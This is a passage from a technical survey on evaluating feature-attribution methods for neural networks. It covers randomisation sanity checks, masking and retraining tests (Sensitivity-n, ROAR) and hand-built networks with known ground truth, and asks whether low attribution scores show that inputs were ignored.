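For example, suppose a network copies its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ into hidden units $a_1$ and $a_2$ and then adds them. At $(1,1)$ the output is 2. With the constant root point $(0,0)$, the hidden relevances are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and each input scores 1. The root point $(0,\,a_2-a_1)$ is also $(0,0)$ at this input, so both hidden units still have a relevance of 1. But the formula for the second unit's relevance is now $a_2-(a_2-a_1)=a_1$, so the next step assigns it to $x_1$. With a root point of zero at the input layer, the scores become 2 and 0. They still add up to the output, but $x_2$ scores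 0 even though it contributes as much as $x_1$.

Sixt and Landgraf also prove that a valid root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, the surrounding area in which a ReLU network has a constant gradient. The usual rules do not ensure this, and in a small test network many root points fell outside the region. The theory therefore gives little reason to treat a zero from these rules as proof that the network ignored part of the input.

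### The case against the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that failing the test can be a sign of a good attribution method. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. It fell further when the patches were chosen by guided backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they were chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation had done worse than all three of those methods under randomisation.

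One of their explanations is that the usual measure of similarity rewards noise. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random numbers have a covariance near zero, so they get a very low similarity and pass with distinction. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which may account for part of their success.

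A feature's score can also stay low after the upper layers are randomised because the lower layers do not respond to that feature. The upper layers then cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a correct method should give it a score of 0 both times. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. In the LRP maps, a lake and a patch of grass had low scores before and after randomisation.

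The logic is sound, but the evidence that $\phi$ hardly responds to the lake is weaker. To confirm this, Binder and colleagues drew another LRP map, this time for the activations of $\phi$. Changing the lake's pixels and comparing the activations before and after would have tested this without relying on LRP.

They add two reasons why a correct map may also keep its high scores. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer can leave the outputs similar. Strong activations also tend to dominate regardless of the weights above them. If two groups of units of the same size feed a neuron with random weights, and one group is ten times as active as the other, their theorem implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one.

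These arguments don't explain the cat and dog maps, because Sixt and colleagues drew both from the same trained network. The occlusion results don't show that low scores are reliable either, since Binder and colleagues blurred only the patches with the highest scores. A method could give high scores to 30 important patches and still give a low score to another important one.

### Maps that resemble the input

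Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that a map that barely depends on the later layers can still find patches that matter because the modified rules partly reconstruct the input. A ReLU is active only when its weights point roughly in the direction of the input. The rules discard negative relevance, so they add up the weights of active units, and with enough random units the sum points in the direction of the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a random network with one hidden layer.

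High-scoring pixels are then those that activate many neurons, and removing them disrupts almost any decision. Low scores are weak evidence of whether the network used a pixel. In a random network of this kind, a pixel would score low because its value is close to zero. After training, the maps look less like the input and mostly show the edges of the main object.

Zheng and colleagues present two experiments against the earlier accounts. When they deleted most of the weights instead of randomising them, the maps changed a lot, which they take as evidence against the rank-1 explanation. However, deleting connections creates many zeros, and Sixt and colleagues' theorem applies only when columns overlap. The other experiment is more convincing. They propagated relevance only from the weakest 10% of active units in the higher layers and got nearly the same map as when they used the strongest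 10%, so strong activations cannot be the whole explanation.

### Revised tests

The result of such a test often depends on how researchers compare the maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, a variant of LRP. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was about 1.00, but SSIM was about 0.45 to 0.56. The rank correlation matters more for finding ignored pixels, because a value this high means that the same pixels scored lowest both times.

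Cosine similarity can mislead in the opposite direction. The maps $(1.0, 1.1, 1.2)$ and $(1.2, 1.1, 1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but rank the three inputs in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a smooth, non-negative map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, even though the rank correlation was negative and the top tenth of the patches overlapped hardly more than they would by chance.

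The result of these tests also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared the trained networks with a random one. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results can also depend on how one draws the random weights.

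A different approach leaves the network intact and compares the maps for all its classes. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, put these maps side by side as the columns of a matrix, each scaled to add up to 1, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$. These measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in independent directions. If only $\sigma_1$ is non-zero, the matrix has rank 1 and every class has the same map. A large $\sigma_1$ means that the method can amplify noise. Their score combines the two concerns:

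$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}$$

It equals 1 at rank 1 and rises as the maps become more distinct relative to the largest amplification.

Maess and colleagues tested LRP's gamma rule, which increases the influence of positive weights by an amount set by $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0$ it is the epsilon rule with negligible $\varepsilon$, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z+ rule. On VGG-16, $\gamma=0.005$ gave noisy maps that differed between classes, while $\gamma=0.3$ gave clean maps that hardly differed between classes. The combined score was best at $\gamma=0.04$, but when they removed the top 5% of pixels and tracked the prediction, the best setting was 0.3. A setting that makes the maps of different classes more alike can therefore score best on an occlusion test, which fits the conflict that Binder and colleagues found. On a network for handwritten digits,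 the two best settings were closer, at 0.04 and 0.07.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) defend the positive-leaning rules on other grounds in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They prove limits on the size of LRP scores. For the beta rule, which weights positive contributions by $1+\beta$ and negative ones by $-\beta$, these limits do not depend on the size of the network's weights, unlike the corresponding limit for gradients. Averages over many altered copies of an image therefore have stronger guarantees of converging. In their tests on three networks, maps identified the important pixels less well when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low, since both give negative contributions more influence. Because the limits only restrict how large scores can get, they cannot show that the network ignored a feature with a small score.

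### Low scores after a pass or a failure

When a method's map stays the same after some layers are randomised, its low scores provide no evidence about those layers. A particular low score may still be correct if the lower layers discard the feature. One can test this for a chosen set of replacement values by substituting each one and checking whether the lower layers' activations change.

Passing the test shows that the scores depend on the weights, but wrong scores can depend on them too. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from the earlier table has a gradient of 0 at $x=2$, although it uses $x$. Replacing the inner weight of −1 with a random value of 0.5 gives $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1+0.5x)$, whose gradient there is −0.5. The gradient passes the test because the score has changed, even though the original score of 0 was misleading. Sarpong and Commey therefore call these checks necessary but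 not sufficient. Binder and colleagues would use them only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. The tests don't change the input, so they can't show whether the trained network's output would respond to a change in a low-scoring region.

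## Tests that mask the input

Masking tests change the input and leave the network intact. A researcher replaces some of the features with a substitute, usually zeros or an average colour, and compares the change in the output with the scores of those features. If the prediction stays about the same when the low-scoring features are replaced together, the network can make it without that group, at least with that substitute. However, most published tests evaluate an attribution method by its average result over many images, and a good average doesn't guarantee that any particular low score is right.

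### Adding up the scores

Ancona and colleagues introduced Sensitivity-n, the main test of whether the sizes of scores can be taken literally. A method satisfies it on an input $x$ if, for every set $T$ of $n$ features, the scores $R_i$ add up to the fall in the output after setting all of $T$ to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in T} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{[T=0]}).$$

Sensitivity-1 is the definition of occlusion with a zero baseline, so occlusion always satisfies it. When $n$ is the total number of features, Sensitivity-$n$ is completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies.

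The difficulty is to satisfy the condition for small and large sets at once. Take the earlier function $g = \min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$:

| Inputs set to 0 | Fall in output | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of Integrated Gradients scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 0 and 0, while Sensitivity-2 requires a total of 1. No pair of scores can do both.

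Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear. In a linear model, all of these methods score each feature as its weight times its value, so the scores of any set of features add up to the set's joint effect. They argue that a nonlinear model must have two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's score to equal its separate effect, and Sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to add up to the joint effect, so the scores can't satisfy both conditions.

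Strictly, the problem is interaction between features, not curvature. The function $x_1^2 + x_2$ is not linear, but occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give it the scores $x_1^2$ and $x_2$, which add up correctly for every set. (Gradient times input gives $2x_1^2$ for the first feature and fails.)

When features do interact, some error is unavoidable. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, add up the absolute errors over all possible sets of features and look for the scores that make this total smallest. For $g$, with scores $a_1$ and $a_2$, the total is

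$$|a_1| + |a_2| + |1 - a_1 - a_2|,$$

which is never less than 1. The occlusion scores of 0 and 0 put the whole error on the pair, and the Integrated Gradients scores of 0.5 and 0.5 put it on the single features. Both reach the minimum of 1, so the total error gives no reason to prefer one over the other, even though only the first pair would lead a reader to think that $g$ ignores its inputs.

You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for sums of two products that share some of their factors. In their calculations, the smallest possible error grew roughly exponentially with the number of features, partly because the error is summed over sets of features and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. They propose scoring groups of features instead of single ones, and prove that $m$ well-chosen groups are enough to eliminate the error for a polynomial with $m$ terms.

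### Measured correlations

Since exact equality is out of reach for most networks, Ancona and colleagues measure how closely the two sides of the equation move together. For one input and one value of $n$, they draw 100 random sets $T$ of $n$ features and calculate the Pearson correlation

$$\mathrm{corr}\left(\sum_{i\in T} R_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{[T=0]})\right)$$

over those sets. They average the result over 1,000 examples and repeat the procedure for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features.

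In all their experiments, the correlation for occlusion necessarily started at its maximum and fell steadily as $n$ grew. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the effects of many features together. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was as high as possible for almost every $n$. That network was nearly linear, so each word contributed about the same amount whatever the context. On Inception V3, a much larger image network, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output.

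Schulz and colleagues ran the same test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. When they masked single pixels, the correlations for all methods lay in the lowest 10% of the scale. Masking tiles of 8 by 8 pixels raised them to about 30%. Occlusion with tiles of that size correlated perfectly for small $n$, because its scores are the drops that the test measures. When the masks covered more than about 2,000 pixels, IBA, a noise-based method that Schulz and colleagues developed, did best on both networks.

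A correlation of 0.1 means that the summed scores account for 1% of the variation in how far the logit falls, and a correlation of 0.3 means 9%. These correlations are too low to justify reading a score of 2 as twice the effect of a score of 1, or adding up a region's scores to estimate what would happen without it. They are partly due to the design of the test, since changing the size of the mask roughly tripled the correlation on the same networks. A random scatter of black pixels also forms a texture, which may affect the output in ways that no set of pixel scores could predict.

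Even a high correlation would not show that an individual low score is correct. Suppose a linear model has 100 features, of which 50 add 1 to the output and 50 add nothing. A method scores every feature correctly except one, which adds 1 but gets a score of 0. Over all sets of $n$ features, the correlation is 0.98 for every $n$ from 1 to 99. A single such mistake would be even harder to notice in an image with 50,000 pixels.

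The correlation also cannot show whether a score of zero means that a feature has no effect. All the sets in one calculation have the same size, so adding a constant to every score adds the same amount to every sum and leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, the three features of the function $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ add 1, 2 and 3 to the output. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 correlate perfectly with the falls in output for $n=1$ and $n=2$, even though the feature with a score of 0 adds 1 to the output. The exact form of Sensitivity-n would detect this error, but the correlation that researchers measure does not.

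### Removing the highest or lowest scores first

Degradation tests use only the order of the scores. The researcher divides an image into tiles, ranks them by the total score of their pixels, and replaces them one by one with a constant colour. If the ranking is good, the prediction should fail after few replacements when the most relevant tiles are replaced first, and only after many when the least relevant are replaced first.

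The second direction is more useful for judging low scores. If removing an image's lowest-ranked tiles does not disrupt the prediction, the network did not need that set of tiles for that image. Schulz and colleagues point out a further weakness of the first direction. A network can be so sensitive to small changes that removing a tile disrupts the prediction even if the tile contains nothing meaningful.

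They combine the two directions in one number. They first rescale the probability $p$ of the target class to

$$s = \frac{p-b}{t-b},$$

where $t$ is the average top probability for intact images and $b$ the average output for fully degraded ones. The degradation score is the area between the two curves of $s$, so a random ranking scores 0. These are some of their results with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels:

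| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient, with sign | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.287 | 0.326 |
| Occlusion, 8 by 8 tiles | 0.162 | 0.267 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 |
| LRP, z+ rule | not tested | 0.471 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.460 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 |
| IBA | 0.572 | 0.582 |

IBA's lead means somewhat less because Schulz and colleagues chose its settings by searching for the best degradation score, but used the inventors' suggested settings for the other methods.

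The two gradient rows use the same numbers, one with their signs and one without. Positive and negative gradients probably cancel when the test adds them up over a tile, so a tile full of sensitive pixels can have a total near zero. Occlusion is perfect at Sensitivity-n for small $n$ but does badly in this test, which removes tiles cumulatively, because the effect of removing each tile alone poorly predicts their combined effect.

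The z+ rule and guided backpropagation both beat Integrated Gradients despite doing badly in the randomisation tests, the same conflict that Binder and colleagues found. Combining the two directions into one score also hides how much removing the low-scoring tiles harms the prediction. A method whose curves have areas of 0.8 and 0.3 gets the same score as one with 0.6 and 0.1, but removing those tiles does more harm in the second case.

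The comparison can also depend on how much of the image the researcher removes. Ancona and colleagues removed single pixels from the handwritten zero described earlier. Removing them in the order ranked by occlusion lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking lowered it more. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found a different pattern on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Following the Integrated Gradients ranking lowered the output fastest at the start, but the decline then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are small changes that mislead a network without removing much content, and notes that the occlusion and LRP rankings did not lead to them.

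Extreme values can also distort any test that adds up scores. Schulz and colleagues considered measuring how much of the total score lies inside a box drawn around the object in a photograph. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored best on this measure because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. When they instead counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the box, the gradient's share was 0.259, compared with 0.620 for IBA and 0.167 for a random ranking. The sums in Sensitivity-n can be distorted in the same way, since one huge score can outweigh thousands of small ones.

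### Masked images are unlike the training data

A photograph with black squares or thousands of grey dots is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the prediction fails, the cause may be that information was lost or that the image is unfamiliar. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the most serious flaws of pixel-by-pixel tests, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises the same objection to Sensitivity-n.

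In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained from scratch on images masked this way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

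This objection weakens one result of a masking test more than the other. If masking a low-scoring region lowers the output, the drop may be an artefact, so it is weak evidence that the network relied on the region. If the output stays the same, the region was dispensable, because the network kept its prediction without it, even on a strange image. The network may still normally use the region, since an artefact could have raised the output by as much as the lost information lowered it.

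### Retraining on the masked images

Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), on this observation. They compute an attribution map for every training and test image, replace a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, with the average colour, and train a new network on the result. The more accuracy falls, the better they rate the map. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each combination.

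The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels. Squaring their scores, which moves large negative values to the top of the ranking, made them slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute scores for 15 copies of the image, each with different random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared scores.

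Other researchers confirmed parts of this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that Integrated Gradients did poorly on ROAR despite satisfying completeness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports that removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

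These results show that the top-ranked pixels were replaceable, not that the original network ignored them. For example, a network might use only the first column of a table whose second column is a copy of the first. A correct method gives the second column a score of 0. If we remove the first column and retrain, the new network learns to use the copy and loses no accuracy. A wrong method, which gives the first column 0 and the second a high score, gets the same result, so we cannot use ROAR to determine which score of 0 is correct.

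Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that redundant features are a problem. They argue that one can detect redundant features by removing more and more of them until accuracy drops sharply. This works for finding which features contain information about the label. *GANMEX* (2020) states that because ROAR measures a series of retrained models, it is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

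Their own artificial example illustrates how far apart the two questions can be. It has 16 columns, generated as

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ are noise, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero. Hooker and colleagues regard the other 12 columns as uninformative, and a ranking that puts those 12 first as the worst possible. When they removed columns in that order from a fitted linear model, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining it stayed level until the 12 columns had gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking.

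But a good linear model uses those 12 columns. They contain the noise $\eta$, which also overwhelms the signal in the first four, so the model can subtract it and estimate $z$ more accurately. Removing the 12 columns without retraining disrupts this subtraction, but a retrained model can cancel the noise using the remaining four alone. The test without retraining was therefore better for determining whether a given model ignored a column, and a score of 0 for all 12 would have been wrong.

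Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse procedure, keeping the highest-scoring pixels, removing the rest and retraining. This comes closest to testing low scores, but it hardly distinguished between the attribution methods. Networks retrained on a random tenth of the pixels are still highly accurate, so almost any ranking keeps enough information.

Another problem is that the benchmark rewards blurry maps, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They removed half of each bird photograph in two ways that did not depend on any network. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they removed random pixels but 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. This is because a rectangle can take away the whole bird, while neighbouring pixels make up for scattered missing ones.

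Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model (by the data processing inequality). Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second kind of smoothing improved it in 74. The figures for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such side effects, were 78 and 76.

They also construct a case in which a map that contains no information about the model gets a better ROAR result. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. Some models' maps rank the first pixel higher, and others rank the second higher. The test removes the higher-ranked pixel, so the label stays readable whenever the map ranks the second pixel higher. If we replace all the maps with a fixed one that ranks the first pixel higher, the label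 is lost every time and the ROAR result improves, even though the map is now the same for every model. Blurring is a particular concern for anyone interested in low scores, because it raises the scores of pixels next to high-scoring ones.

### How reliable the tests are

A grade for an attribution method is useful only if it would stay similar with another image or another reasonable way of masking. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked this on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one network trained on that dataset. They compared absolute gradients, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition, DeepSHAP and, as a control, an edge detector that does not use the network.

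They first asked whether a test ranks these five in the same order from one image to the next. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random rankings give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in any version of the tests was 0.48, for removing the 100 highest-scoring pixels, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector, which did consistently badly. For removing the lowest-scoring pixels first, no version exceeded 0.28. A method that wins on average may therefore do worse than its rivals on the particular image that a doctor or engineer is looking at.

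The ranking also depended on the replacement colour. When the researchers replaced the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input did best with the average colour and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. They suggest that giving all the pixels along an edge the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible, while random colours destroy it.

Removing the highest-scored pixels first and removing the lowest-scored pixels first ranked the methods in opposite orders. When the lowest-scored pixels went first, the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition did best, and gradient times input did worst. Tomsett and colleagues say the first two did well because they give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little that helps to identify the object. An edge detector's low scores can therefore pass the test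 even though it uses no information about the network.

The second reason is that the lowest scores can be negative rather than close to zero. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to pixels that supposedly count against the prediction, so masking the lowest scores first begins with the most negative of these. On this network, both methods did worse than a random order in this test, although they did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less. To test scores near zero, a researcher would have to sort by absolute value.

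Tomsett and colleagues caution that their results come from one network and show only that such tests can be unreliable. Sarpong and Commey conclude that researchers should use several different tests and report where the tests disagree. That would reduce the risk of choosing an attribution method by accident, but agreement between several average results would still not confirm that a particular attribution score of zero is correct.

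### Leaving out one word at a time

In language models, the usual reference for a word's importance is its *leave-one-out* score, which comes from applying occlusion to a single token. This is slow on long texts, so researchers would like to use relevance propagation to approximate the scores with less compute.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests two versions of LRP on BERT, a transformer, trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The versions differ in how they treat attention, which multiplies the content of each token by a weight. AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the weights and the content, while CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the content. The table gives each version's average correlation with the leave-one-out scores, and a degradation score that compares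 removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant tokens first. SST consists of short texts and IMDB of longer ones.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Degradation, SST | Degradation, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

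Even the best correlation, 0.52, accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the leave-one-out scores, and on the longer texts neither version of LRP accounts for as much as 7%. Hiding a token with a low LRP score may therefore change the output considerably. Integrated Gradients scores were unrelated to the effect of hiding single tokens.

You et al. identify the softmax that produces the attention weights as one of two sources of error in AttnLRP. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slope at the current input, which can badly underestimate the effect of removing a token when attention is spread evenly. Switching to the CP-LRP rule in a single layer helped most when that layer was in the middle or later part of the network. This improvement is somewhat surprising because CP-LRP gives tokens no credit for directing attention elsewhere.

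The other source is multiplication. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$ is 24, and setting any input to zero lowers it by 24. A network can compute it as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ or $x_1(x_2x_3)$. AttnLRP splits the relevance in half at each multiplication, so the scores for the same function are 6, 6 and 12 in the first case and 12, 6 and 6 in the second. In two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and close to 0 with leave-one-out.

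The leave-one-out scores are not a gold standard either. Their degradation scores were lower than those of both LRP versions, and less than half as high on the longer reviews. A likely reason is that long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so removing either "dreadful" or "awful" can have little effect while the other remains, as with the two inputs of OR.

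## Experiments in which the used inputs are known

Researchers can get a more reliable reference than leave-one-out scores by controlling which inputs the network uses. They can set the weights by hand, cut connections, generate custom inputs, or plant a feature in the training data, and then count the attribution method's errors. Each error is either a *false negative*, an input that the network uses but that scores low, or a *false positive*, an unused input that scores high.

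A false-negative rate from one experiment, meaning the share of used inputs that scored low, is not enough to judge a low score on another network. Someone looking at a heatmap wants to know what share of the low-scoring inputs the network uses, and that also depends on how many inputs it uses overall. Suppose a method gives low scores to 20% of used pixels and 90% of unused ones. If the network uses 100 of an image's 1,000 pixels, 830 pixels score low and the network uses 20 of them, about 2%. If it uses 900, then 270 score low and it uses 180 of those, or two thirds.

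### Networks that read letters

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) wrote by hand the weights of four LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The simplest determines whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its memory is a single counter, which goes up by a fixed amount for each a and down by the same amount for each b.

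The correct answer for the string aabba is True. After four letters the counter is back at 0, so the memory contributes 0 at the last step. LRP divides relevance in proportion to contributions, so it gives all of it to the final a and none to the first four letters. But the first a is needed, because deleting it leaves two of each letter and changes the answer to False.

This happens to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. Hao suspected that a counter at exactly 0 caused this, and tested the idea by letting the memory leak a little. An LSTM's gates multiply its signals by numbers between 0 and 1, and a setting $m$ determined how close the hand-built gates came to 1. Hao ran each version on 1,000 strings with at least one balanced opening.

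| Gate setting $m$ | Accuracy | Strings whose balanced openings score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The last four networks answered every string correctly, but the share of strings with these false zeros ranges from 22% to 99.8%, so accuracy does not predict that share.

Plain gradients did even worse on this task, giving every letter in every string a score of 0. Each letter enters the network as a vector with one entry for a and one for b. The gradients for the two entries are equal and opposite, so they cancelled when Hao added them to get one score per letter. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave the expected scores for the answer True. For the answer False, all five methods gave every letter a score of 0 because its logit is constant (the one-class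 problem described earlier).

Two more of the networks classify every string the same way but use different methods. Both check whether a string contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, with the letters in that order but not necessarily adjacent. One network keeps counters, and the other imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. In the string aacb, the two a's and the b are relevant. On the counter network, occlusion and gradient times input gave both a's a score of 0, because either a can form the pair ab without the other. On the automaton network, the gradient, gradient times input and LRP gave a non-zero score only to the last letter of a string.

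Hao then repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no pair remained. The table gives the average share of the string deleted.

| Order of deletion | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |

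Integrated Gradients performed close to the best possible on one network and close to random on the other. A developer who knows only how a trained network behaves cannot tell which case applies to it.

The fourth network predicts the next closing bracket. Because of saturation, all three gradient-based methods gave every symbol a score of 0. LRP identified the matching bracket whenever there was one, so it was the best method here, although it was the method that gave false zeros in the counting task.

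Hao's gates are far closer to 1 than training usually makes them, which exaggerates the saturation. The counters are realistic, since earlier research cited by Hao found that LSTMs learn to count using their memory. The experiments prove that these failures can occur in networks that work perfectly, but they don't measure how often the failures occur after training.

### Networks that count pixels

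Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, did the same for images. Their main network receives a picture with four coloured patches on a dark grey background and names the colour with the most pixels. They built it from small circuits such as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr),$$

which outputs 1 for whole numbers above $i$ and 0 for the rest. Subtracting the circuit for "above $N$" from the one for "above $N-1$" gives a detector for the number $N$. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, recognise one exact colour, and later layers count the matches. Every coloured pixel counts equally. Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability, and pixels of the other three colours lower it.

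They compared each map with the correct one by precision and recall. If $a_j$ is the score of pixel $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ is its true contribution, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

False negatives reduce recall and false positives reduce precision. A method passed if its $F_1$ score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was at least 0.5.

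| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Pass with the grey background as baseline, fail with black |
| DeepSHAP | Passes if the signs are ignored, fails on positive or negative scores separately |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how the image is divided |
| Grad-CAM, IBA, Extremal Perturbation | Pass on pixels of the winning colour |

LIME divides the image into segments, hides many combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction.

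Passing the test is weak evidence that a method's low scores identify unused pixels. With perfect precision, a recall of one third is enough for an $F_1$ of 0.5, so a method could pass while two thirds of the used pixels scored 0. The recall formula also doesn't count false negatives directly, since it gives 0.5 both when half the used pixels score 1 and the rest score 0, and when all of them score 0.5.

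Like the z+ rule, the methods in the last row report only positive contributions. Suppose an image has 400 red pixels, 300 green, 200 blue and 100 yellow, so the result is red. Even a perfect positive-only map gives a score of 0 to the 600 pixels that aren't red, although all 1,000 pixels determine the result.

A second network counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and LRP had the best possible precision and recall on nearly all images, but completeness causes some exceptions. An image with 90 white pixels has a remainder of 0, the same as a black image, so its scores must sum to 0. Because the white pixels are interchangeable, each of them scores 0, yet removing any one of them changes the output from 0 to 29. If all remainders are equally common, this affects one image in 30.

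The correct map for this network also gives 0 to every black pixel, because black pixels match the baseline, even though turning one white would change the count. The experiment therefore tests only whether a method finds the pixels that contributed to the count.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the masking tests of the previous section against their own correct maps. They built the colour-counting network to react unpredictably to colours it was not designed for, as trained networks may do with unfamiliar images. They then ranked eight attribution methods by each masking test and by agreement with the correct maps. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.02 for a test that adds pixels to a blank image in order of their scores, 0.47 for removing pixels, and 0.65 for Sensitivity-n. Without the unpredictable reactions, the correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. These figures are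 rough because they come from only eight methods, but they support the objection that unfamiliar images distort masking tests.

### Photographs that cannot reach the output

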